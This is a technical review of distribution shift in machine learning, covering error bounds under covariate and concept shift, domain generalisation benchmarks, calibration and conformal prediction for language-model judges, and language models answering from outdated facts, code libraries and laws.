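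A failure at one hidden hospital disproves the claim that a method works at every hospital, but successes prove much less because each hospital counts as a single case, however many patients it has. Suppose a developer tests a finished system at ten hospitals drawn at random from a large group. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that the average error over the whole group is at most 39 percentage points above the average of the ten. If the next hospital is exchangeable with these ten, the chance that its error is higher than all of theirs is at most 1 in 11. Benchmarks rarely meet even these conditions, since researchers usually choose domains for which they can get data.

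### Classical bounds, computed for neural networks

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 published bounds on the target error. None of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that, like λ, requires target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two image tasks built so that covariate shift and overlap hold. One task mixes plain handwritten digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, and the other mixes chest X-rays from two collections. The largest density ratio is about 11 in both tasks.

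Bounds based on the VC dimension are useless for networks of this size, so they used PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a network whose parameters are drawn at random from a normal distribution around the trained values, called the posterior. The developer also chooses a prior, a distribution that must not depend on the cases used to compute the bound. The further training moves the posterior from the prior, the larger the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between them. With importance weights of at most B and m source cases, the average target error of the random networks is at most

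R̂_w / γ + B · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂_w is their weighted source error and γ a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5, m is 50,000 and the divergence is 10,000. The second term is then 40 percentage points without a shift and 440 points with B = 11, so the shift multiplies a penalty that was already large.

With a prior chosen without any data, all four bounds were above 100% on the digit task and also vacuous on the X-rays. Breitholtz and Johansson then trained each network briefly on part of the source data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound on the remaining data. In the example above, reducing the divergence to 100 would lower the penalty to 4.5 points. Some of the bounds became informative, and the weighted bound was the tightest that a developer could compute without target labels.

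Breitholtz and Johansson tested the guarantee under favourable conditions. They used exact weights, and they point out that many standard benchmarks lack overlap, such as one that shifts from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. The guarantee also applies to the average over random networks, not to any particular one.

A developer who keeps some labelled source cases out of training doesn't need the divergence term, but uneven weights still loosen the bound. With 10,000 held-out cases and weights of at most 11, Hoeffding's inequality adds 13.5 percentage points to the weighted error.

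### Bounds from disagreement

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), replaces the density ratio with a second classifier. Let y* be the correct labelling rule, which they assume is the same for source and target. For any two rules h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)

By definition, R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h, y*). The last term is unknown, so the developer trains a critic h′ that agrees with h on source inputs as much as possible and disagrees with it on target inputs as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

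R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_P(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) )

where the hats mark estimates from n_P source and n_Q target cases. Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With 10,000 cases from each side and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5 + 28 + 3.4, or about 36%.

The HΔH-divergence takes the maximum over all pairs of classifiers. Here h stays fixed and the critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or of its logits, the scores it computes for each class. This makes the bound much tighter, but its validity depends mainly on the condition on the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg show that, apart from sampling error, this condition is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that it is plausible because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail.

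The interleaved points from the impossibility theorems violate the condition. Every threshold has a discrepancy of at most 0.1% from the classifier that labels everything 0, even though that classifier mislabels every target point.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks with many shifts and several training methods. They compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence on unlabelled target inputs. The simplest uses the average confidence as its estimate. Thresholded confidence sets a cut-off so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target inputs above it as the estimate. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target look alike.

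| Method | Average distance from the true accuracy | Shifts in which the error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Disagreement, internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Disagreement, logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Disagreement, logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% |

Thresholded confidence was closest on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of the shifts, by a mean of 8.4 points. The confidence methods also tended to be furthest off when accuracy was lowest. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make them more cautious by learning a correction on all datasets but one and applying it to the remaining one. The corrected estimates came fairly close to the intended reliability but did not reach it.

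The disagreement bound was less reliable for networks trained to make source and target look alike. For these networks, the version with logits held in only 75% of the shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because a critic with a large discrepancy would help to tell source from target, and this training removes the features such a critic would need.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) makes the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target overlap, the critic has to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs, so *ODD* gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that a domain classifier rates as likely to come from the source. With logits, this reduced the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points. However, the bound also held in fewer shifts, 93% instead of 99%, although its nominal failure rate was 1%.

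### Accuracy on a line

Other methods use many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared source and target accuracy for models that differed in architecture, settings, training time and amount of data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on variants of two photograph collections, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The correlation is tighter than domain adaptation theory would suggest, since the theory's bounds allow two models with the same source accuracy to differ widely on the target.

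Accuracy can fall on the target even when source and target accuracy are correlated across models. Suppose models with 92% and 96% source accuracy reach 83% and 89% on the target. The line through these points predicts 86% for a model with 94% source accuracy. But fitting this line requires target labels to measure the accuracy of at least the first two models.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes this requirement. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same answer, which a developer can measure without labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows one with almost the same slope and intercept. If pairs of networks that agree on 92% and 96% of source inputs agree on 83% and 89% of target inputs, the developer obtains the same prediction of 86%. The developer can also check whether the agreement points form a line.

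Neither pattern always holds. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for the tissue slides in WILDS, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* limits its claims to the networks and benchmarks it tested. The second method can also fail under concept shift without its check detecting the failure, because a change in the correct labels does not affect how often the networks agree.

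### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on another from which the developer has no data. Methods include invariant risk minimisation and matching representations across domains. The natural baseline is ordinary training on the pooled data.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed test suite and used it to compare nine algorithms, including ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation. They tested the algorithms on seven image datasets, hiding each domain in turn. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for the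 best method and 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

How settings were chosen mattered most on the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads on the test data. When settings were chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimisation reached 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. When they were chosen on labelled target data, accuracy rose to 70.2% and 58.5% respectively. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a better model, but a developer would have needed target labels to identify it.

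Later comparisons on DomainBed found similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study from the same year in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all recent competitors. Large gains have come instead from pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that start from CLIP, a type of model trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. They measured how well CLIP matched each test image to the text of its correct label before further training. Final accuracy was close to 100% for well-matched images and could be almost zero for poorly matched ones. On the poorly matched images, recent methods did no better than older ones.

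A held-out domain may also not be new to the model. If the original training data included sketches from the web, the model has already seen sketches, even if the experimenter leaves them out of the last stage of training. A good result on sketches may then reflect what the model learned about them earlier.

The newest comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It includes 7,402 networks trained with nine methods on six datasets. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains for four of the methods and for networks trained on the target itself.

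| Method | Kitchen actions (video and sound) | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| JAT | 63.0% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 66.1% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Trained on the target | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That description fits the sentiment task but understates MOOSA's eight-point gain on motor faults. MOOSA adds training tasks such as translating between types of input, so its gain is not clear evidence that invariance helps. JAT, which trains representations to be similar across domains, gained only one point on motor faults. The rankings also change between tasks. MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions but the worst of nine on motor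 faults.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Image benchmarks mostly test changes in the inputs. A cartoon and a photograph of a dog have the same label, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven datasets the domain probably does not affect an image's correct label. The exception is an artificial dataset of coloured digits.

Tables of personal or medical records often omit something that affects the label. Suppose a table records age, education and occupation, and the label is whether a person has a high income. Among people with identical records, 80% of those in expensive cities have a high income, but only 30% of those elsewhere do. If 20% of these people live in expensive cities in the source and 60% in the target, the share with a high income rises from 40% to 60%, and the best prediction for the same record changes from "no" to "yes". This is concept shift,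 but it would have been covariate shift if the table had included the city.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to distribution shift in tabular data, despite the use of such data in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts* (2023) and found that the distribution of the label given the input often changes in tabular data. Weighting by inputs cannot correct this kind of change, and results from image benchmarks may be a poor guide to how methods perform on tabular data.

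With labels from both domains, a researcher can separate the two effects:

R_Q − R_P = ( E_P[w · ℓ] − R_P ) + ( R_Q − E_P[w · ℓ] )

The first bracket is the change in error that the new inputs alone would cause, and the second is the change caused by different labels for the same inputs. In the support example, the source error was 2.9% and the weighted error was 11%. If the company labelled a sample of new questions and found an error of 15%, the new mix of topics would account for 8.1 points of the increase and changed replies for 4. The calculation requires overlap and correct weights, since an error in the weights affects both parts.

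### Importance weights in deep networks

Even under covariate shift, weighting the training cases may have little effect on a deep network. Deep networks can often classify every training case correctly, and those that do have zero weighted training error whatever the weights are. The weights therefore don't affect which of these networks has the lowest error in training.

Training normally minimises a smoother loss, and weights do affect the result at first. Suppose a model computes the score ax + b and answers 1 when the score is positive. It has two training cases, one at x = −1 with label 0 and weight 1, and one at x = 1 with label 1 and weight 10. For the usual logistic loss and a large a, the best b is ½ ln 10, or 1.15, which puts the boundary between the two answers at −1.15/a. Without weights, the boundary would be at 0. But a larger a always reduces the loss, so training keeps increasing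 a. The boundary is at −0.12 when a is 10 and at −0.01 when a is 100, so the effect of the weights gradually disappears.

Byrd and Lipton observed this fading in realistic networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as the example would suggest, since such a penalty stops a from growing there. Xu and co-authors later gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). When a network can separate the training data, the importance weights affect the course of training but not the boundary it eventually approaches, so a developer who stops training early may still see an effect.

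DomainBed tests a related method, group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight during training to domains with larger errors. Its average accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. These weights depend on errors rather than on a density ratio, so the result is only indirect evidence about importance weighting.

None of this affects the use of weights to evaluate a finished network. A network that makes no errors on its training cases still makes errors on unseen cases, and the weights determine how much each of those errors counts. Breitholtz and Johansson, for example, trained their networks without weights and applied weights only in the bound.

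## Experiments on language models

A language model's input, the prompt, can be thousands of words long and rarely recurs word for word. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the density ratio directly from such text. Developers therefore first turn each prompt into a list of numbers, such as word counts or an embedding, which a neural network computes so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

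The weights then depend only on these numbers. As with other choices of features, leaving out detail can violate the covariate shift assumption, and keeping too much can eliminate the overlap between the two distributions.

### Recalibrating language-model judges

Many developers use one language model to judge the answers of another. The judge gives each answer a probability of being correct, and developers can use labelled cases to correct badly calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one constant, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant and adds another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) examined whether a correction learned on one kind of task works on another.

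The experiments used eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising, with 40 questions each. Two small language models wrote the answers. Twelve of the thirteen judges were open models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 main transfers. The other judges and the second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.

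In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted the correction to 24 labelled source cases and tested it on 24 target cases. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge that always assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In the main transfers, the uncorrected judges averaged 0.414, and Platt scaling lowered the average to 0.362.

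Afrin and Shihab then weighted the source cases with a domain classifier based on the words and word pairs in each question. Its median AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random target question above a random source question, was 1.0. After they clipped the weights and rescaled them to average 1, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The Brier score stayed at 0.362.

### A high effective sample size without overlap

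An effective sample size this close to the full sample usually suggests that source and target are similar, but it can also occur when a classifier separates them perfectly. Such a classifier gives every source question a similarly low probability of coming from the target. If that probability is 2% and the two samples are equally large, every weight is about 0.02. Correct weights average 1 under P, so an average of 0.02 is a warning that the target lies where the source has no cases. Rescaling the weights to average 1 multiplies each by about 50 and removes this warning. The effective sample size doesn't reflect the low average either, because it depends only on how unequal the weights are.

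The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier assigned weights to the same source questions it had learned from. It also had only 40 training questions but a feature for every word and word pair, and such a classifier can often separate two samples even when they come from the same task.

To check that the weighting itself worked, Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts from the records of the twelve open judges. In the first row of the table, 75% of answers with below-median scores are correct, compared with 25% of those with higher scores. The source has mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Platt scaling can't represent this relation because Afrin and Shihab required its predicted probability to rise with the score. The weights should therefore matter, as they did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

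| Artificial shift | Brier score, no shift correction | Estimated shift correction | Exact shift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with a relation Platt scaling cannot fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs, mild shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label frequencies | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Correct labels for the same score | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The estimated weights worked as well as the exact ones in the first row, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the failure on real tasks. However, these shifts affected only the judge's score, a single number, and each source sample had 200 cases, which makes the problem much easier than weighting text. Afrin and Shihab attribute the failure to missing overlap in the word features and make no claim about other representations. For label shift they used the likelihood method, which helped in the artificial case but worsened the Brier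 score by 0.023 on the real tasks.

### Sixteen labels from the target

Afrin and Shihab also fitted the corrections to 16 labelled target cases that they did not use for testing. The table compares the results with those of the source-fitted corrections in the 448 main transfers.

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% |
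| Platt scaling | 16 target | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target | −0.171 | 9% |

Target labels helped Platt scaling a lot but temperature scaling only a little. The best average score is 0.243, barely below the 0.25 of a judge that always assigns 50%, so much of the improvement may come from making overconfident judges' probabilities less extreme. The harm rates are also uncertain because there are so few questions and judges, with a 95% interval of 0% to 24% for the lowest rate.

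Corrections learned on a different task did more harm to stronger judges. Four newer open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling worsened their scores by 0.018 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, which is lower and so better. Source-fitted Platt scaling raised its score by 0.052, while the version with 16 target labels lowered it by the same amount and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. The Claude results cover only one judge, and Afrin and Shihab treat them as descriptive.

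A developer might instead compare the accuracy of the answers on source and target, and distrust the correction if the gap is large. This also requires target labels, and the gap poorly predicted the change in Brier score under Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) for the first set of answers and 0.09 for the second.

Afrin and Shihab derived a test that uses this gap to prove that a correction has failed. This is possible because a judge's calibration error is at least the difference between its average probability and the share of correct answers. With 16 labels from each side, the sampling margins add up to about 267 percentage points, so the test can never reject a correction. With 1,024 from each side, they still add up to 33 points, and in simulations the test detected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 10 points.

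### Prediction sets weighted by prompt embeddings

Lin and colleagues adapt weighted conformal prediction to prompts. They embed each prompt and estimate the weights with a domain classifier. A new prompt's own weight can force every answer into its prediction set, so they replace it with the largest weight among the calibration prompts, which gives all target prompts the same threshold. For 90% coverage, the sets always contain every answer if the effective sample size is below 9, and the threshold is always finite if the effective sample size is at least 81.

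The replacement gives up the original guarantee of full coverage under covariate shift. Lin and colleagues instead limit the shortfall under three conditions:

- prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in source and target,
- this distribution changes by at most L, in total variation, per unit of distance between embeddings, and
- given the embeddings, the scores are independent, and each depends only on its own prompt's embedding.

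Coverage then falls below the promised level by at most 2L times the weighted average distance between the calibration prompts and the new prompt. With L = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.5, the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. Verifying the first condition requires target labels.

With the replacement weight Lin and colleagues chose, their method does not become more cautious when all calibration weights are low, although they expect it to. The largest weight is then low too, so every prompt's share of the total stays the same. If the classifier gives every calibration prompt the same tiny weight, as it nearly did for the judges, the method is identical to ordinary conformal prediction.

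The weighted and ordinary methods were compared on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, using 16 open language models. Each method was calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target coverage of 90%. The ordinary method's median coverage was below 90% for several models, and for every model, coverage on some pairs was far below 90%. The weighted method raised the median for all 16 models and made low coverage less common, but its prediction sets were modestly larger.

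Coverage rose most for the pairs where the ordinary method had done worst, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. But raising the threshold equally for all pairs could have a similar effect, since coverage that is already nearly complete can't rise much. The subjects all use the same question format, so they differ from each other less than programming differs from summarising. Lin and colleagues say that applying the method to open-ended text would require new scores.

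### Thresholds moved between benchmarks

Some methods let a judge abstain when it is uncertain. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge predicts which of two answers people prefer, and the developer accepts its verdict only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts to at most α, SCOPE chooses the highest threshold at which the n accepted verdicts in the calibration data include at most αn − 1 errors. With α = 10% and n = 500, this allows 49 errors.

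Badshah and colleagues present this as a guarantee for exchangeable cases, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the threshold depends on the new case in the same way as on the calibration cases, but only the calibration cases determine it. Suppose a judge is wrong on 11% of all pairs, and its uncertainty score is unrelated to its errors. Its accepted verdicts are then wrong 11% of the time at any threshold. Yet in 31% of calibration samples, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, which is enough for SCOPE to accept some new verdicts. In the experiments, the scores were informative, and the average error rate was at most about 10% when calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark.

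Moving the threshold to another benchmark could double the error rate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at α = 10%. Brackets show the share of verdicts accepted.

| Calibrated on | Error on MT-Bench | Error on RewardBench | Error on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 10.0% (51%) | 3.5% (67%) | 9.0% (51%) |
| RewardBench | 19.3% (98%) | 9.8% (98%) | 20.3% (98%) |
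| Chatbot Arena | 10.7% (56%) | 3.8% (71%) | 9.9% (55%) |

Without abstaining, this judge is wrong on 12% of RewardBench pairs, so it meets the 10% limit by rejecting only the most uncertain 2%. On Chatbot Arena it is wrong on 22% of pairs, but the threshold from RewardBench still accepts 98% of its verdicts. With thresholds from RewardBench, all four judges exceeded the limit on both other benchmarks, with error rates from 15% to 20%. In the opposite direction, they rejected more verdicts than necessary. In the transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Badshah and colleagues describe as successful, three of the four judges slightly exceeded 10% on MT-Bench, the worst with 12.2%.

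In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on three small models under shifts such as new topics, changed label frequencies and requests that fit none of the offered options. They learned an uncertainty score from several signals and used labelled data and an exact binomial bound to choose its threshold. The error rate among answered cases exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 when the system answered only if a conformal prediction set contained a single option. This comparison favours their method because conformal sets guarantee coverage, not the error rate among answered cases. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee this error rate for unseen shifts.

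### The same questions with different settings

A prediction set can lose coverage even if the questions and correct answers stay the same. Its scores come from the model's probabilities, which depend on settings that a developer may change after calibration. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of different answers more equal. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's parameters with fewer bits, also changes the probabilities slightly.

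Suppose a model slightly prefers one wrong answer to the correct one and gives the correct one a probability of 38% at a temperature of 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that probability to 12%. A prediction set that includes every answer with a probability of at least 35% would then no longer contain the correct answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small language models on four tasks. They combined four temperatures with three levels of quantisation. The table shows the average coverage at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit quantisation, for a target of 90%.

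| Task | Calibrated in the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth task, choosing actions on a mobile phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect varied between models, and some mismatches raised coverage above 90%. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each lower coverage on its own. Their averages don't establish this for quantisation, because nine of the eleven other configurations also differ in temperature.

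Recalibration needs no new labels here, since the correct answers have not changed. The developer can run the model in its new configuration on the old calibration questions and recompute the threshold. If the configuration may change without notice, the developer can compute a threshold for each possible configuration and use the highest. A higher threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least 90% in every configuration the developer included. In the experiments, this restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger.

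## Deployed systems in which the correct response changes

Recomputing a threshold on old calibration questions works only while the recorded answers are still correct. Suppose the support company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. Customers in February and April may ask in identical words whether they can return a coat after 20 days, but the correct reply changes from yes to no.

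As with the swapped labels earlier, unlabelled questions do not reveal this change. If customers keep asking the same questions, a domain classifier does no better than chance, every density ratio is 1, and the weighted estimate of the assistant's error stays at 2.9%.

### A bound from the share of changed answers

The developer can still limit the error if it knows how many answers changed. Let c be the share of questions whose right reply differs between the old and the new rules. When the mix of questions stays the same, the total variation distance is zero, and the earlier bound based on it reduces to

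R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + c

If the mix of questions has also changed, the importance-weighted error replaces R_P(h). The coverage of prediction sets likewise falls by at most c. With c = 4%, the assistant's error is at most 6.9%.

In a task with two labels, if the correct label changes for a fraction c of cases, the error rate rises by exactly c(1 − 2e), where e is the old error rate on those cases. The increase is c if the system was right on all of them and zero if it was guessing at random.

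We cannot estimate c from unlabelled questions, but knowing what the rule change covers may give an upper bound. If the new rule affects only questions about returns, and these make up 6% of all questions, then c is at most 6%. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes another approach, in which experts relabel a fixed set of content after a policy change and compare the new labels with the old ones. If the labels of 20 out of 500 randomly chosen items change, c is below 6% with 95% confidence. The new labels can also be used to measure a classifier's error under the new policy directly, so the bound on c is most useful before anyone has relabelled cases.

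### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) classifies changes by how they occur over time. A sudden change replaces the old answers at once, as the new returns period did on 1 March. In a gradual change, the old and new answers are both in use for a while and the new one becomes more common, as would happen if the 14 days applied only to purchases made from 1 March. A recurring change brings back an earlier answer, for example if the company allows 60 days every December. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual change, in which two mechanisms coexist, from incremental change, in which a single mechanism shifts a little at each step.

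These patterns affect which labels a developer should use. Two weeks after a sudden change, an error rate averaged over the last four weeks shows only half the increase. During a gradual change, c keeps growing, so an estimate from the first week soon becomes too low. When a change recurs every December, labels from last December may be more useful than labels from November.

### When the date or the rule is part of the input

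Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the developer records as the input. Let z be the rule in force when a customer writes. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

where the sum runs over all rules. The right reply under each rule stays the same, and only the rule in force changes. If the input contains z, the change is therefore a covariate shift, just as the income example became one when the table included the city.

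Adding z does not restore a guarantee, because a new date or rule never occurred in the source data. Overlap fails, so weighting old cases cannot help. To answer correctly, the model must have learned how the answer depends on z. A date is enough only if the model also knows which rule applied on that date. Including the rule's text gives the model the rule itself, and the model may have learned from other rules how to apply it.

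*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a legal case in which the correct answer depends on the date. A German police officer suspects a motorist of drunk driving and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful on 3 March 2017 but would have been lawful after the law changed on 24 August 2017.

### Surgery during the Covid-19 pandemic

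Covid-19 changed hospital data in both ways. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict deaths after surgery at one hospital, where about 1% of patients died. In the first wave, the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged patients who die) and recall (the share of deaths flagged) became much worse, but the AUROC of the models built from many decision trees hardly changed.

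Both results are possible because deaths are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients die, and a model flags 50 of them along with 50 survivors. If it then flags another 100 survivors, precision falls from 50% to 25%. But only 1% of survivors have moved up in the ranking, so the AUROC falls by at most about one percentage point.

A researcher can split a rise in the death rate between covariate shift and concept shift in the same way as a rise in error. Suppose 90% of operations used to be planned, with a death rate of 0.5%, and the rest were emergencies, with a death rate of 5%. If emergencies rise to 30% of operations, the new mix alone raises the overall death rate from 0.95% to 1.85%. If the observed rate is 2.5%, the other 0.65 points come from a higher risk among patients with the same record, which is concept shift. Recording each patient's Covid test result could turn this part into covariate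 shift, but no patient from before the pandemic had a positive test, so a model could not learn from the old data how a positive test affects the risk of death.

*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that all the models it tested deteriorated during the pandemic. Weighting the input features or training only on the most recent data did not make them more robust. Weighting features is different from weighting patients by a density ratio, so this result does not show which kind of shift was responsible. The labels given to shifts can also be misleading. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the pandemic as an example of concept drift because hospitals admitted more high-risk patients and fewer mild cases, which on its own is a change in the mix of patients.

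### Facts that changed after training

A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, and some of the facts in them later change. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including football transfers, company figures and drug labels. Every prompt included the current date. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23%). With its own web search, it reached 93.5%, excluding questions it declined to answer.

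All the facts in this test had changed, so c is 100%. If 1% of the questions to an assistant concern changed facts, an error rate of 77% on them adds at most 0.77 percentage points to its overall error. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates outdated answers from invented ones that were never true. Only outdated answers are evidence that a change in the facts caused the error. A model may also make errors because a topic is difficult, so *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes administrative units that the reform did not change for comparison.

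Web search sometimes fails because models do not read the pages they find. When Walters and colleagues asked Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches. Across seven model configurations with identical search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

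Models may skip reading more often on questions that are hard for other reasons, so this comparison alone does not prove that reading helps. A further experiment with 50 outdated claims about sports gives stronger evidence. The open model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the right page, but none when the page was in the prompt. For the smaller qwen3-8b, the count fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

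### Code for outdated library versions

Programs rely on libraries of ready-made functions. A new version of a library may rename a function or change how to call it, so the correct code for a request depends on the installed version. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on 270 changes to Python libraries. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, about 75% of the programs used the new function at least in part, and 43% of those ran without an error. With the full documentation, 66% of the programs that adopted the change ran. Asking the models to reason about or check their code raised this share by about 11 percentage points.

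Outdated knowledge explains only part of these failures. When models did not adopt a change, 16% of the errors came from using the old function and 42% from leaving out the updated one. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, which had no earlier correct use.

Models still fail many programming tasks when the library version is stated. Each task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) is tied to a specific version, and Ashik and colleagues report that the best models solved 48% to 51% of the tasks.

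Developers may deprecate a function long before they remove it, so it is sometimes unclear whether the correct response has changed. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores programs twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them.

### Amended laws and revised guidelines

Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after November 2024. Each question gave the date of the events. They compared how language models answered from their own knowledge, with web search, and with two retrieval methods that supplied only the versions of the law in force on that date. The table shows the share of answers to which another language model gave full marks.

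| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Date filter, search by similarity | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |
| Date filter, choice from table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |

Many questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can get the outcome right by guessing. The instructions may also have lowered the scores in the first row, where the models were given no legal texts, because they told the models to rely only on the texts provided. Claude declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions. Even so, the gap between web search and the date filter is large, and on a subset of the questions accuracy dropped substantially without the filter.

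A model given the right text may still apply it only partly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation and evidence from the revised guideline. They tested 1,709 revisions and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

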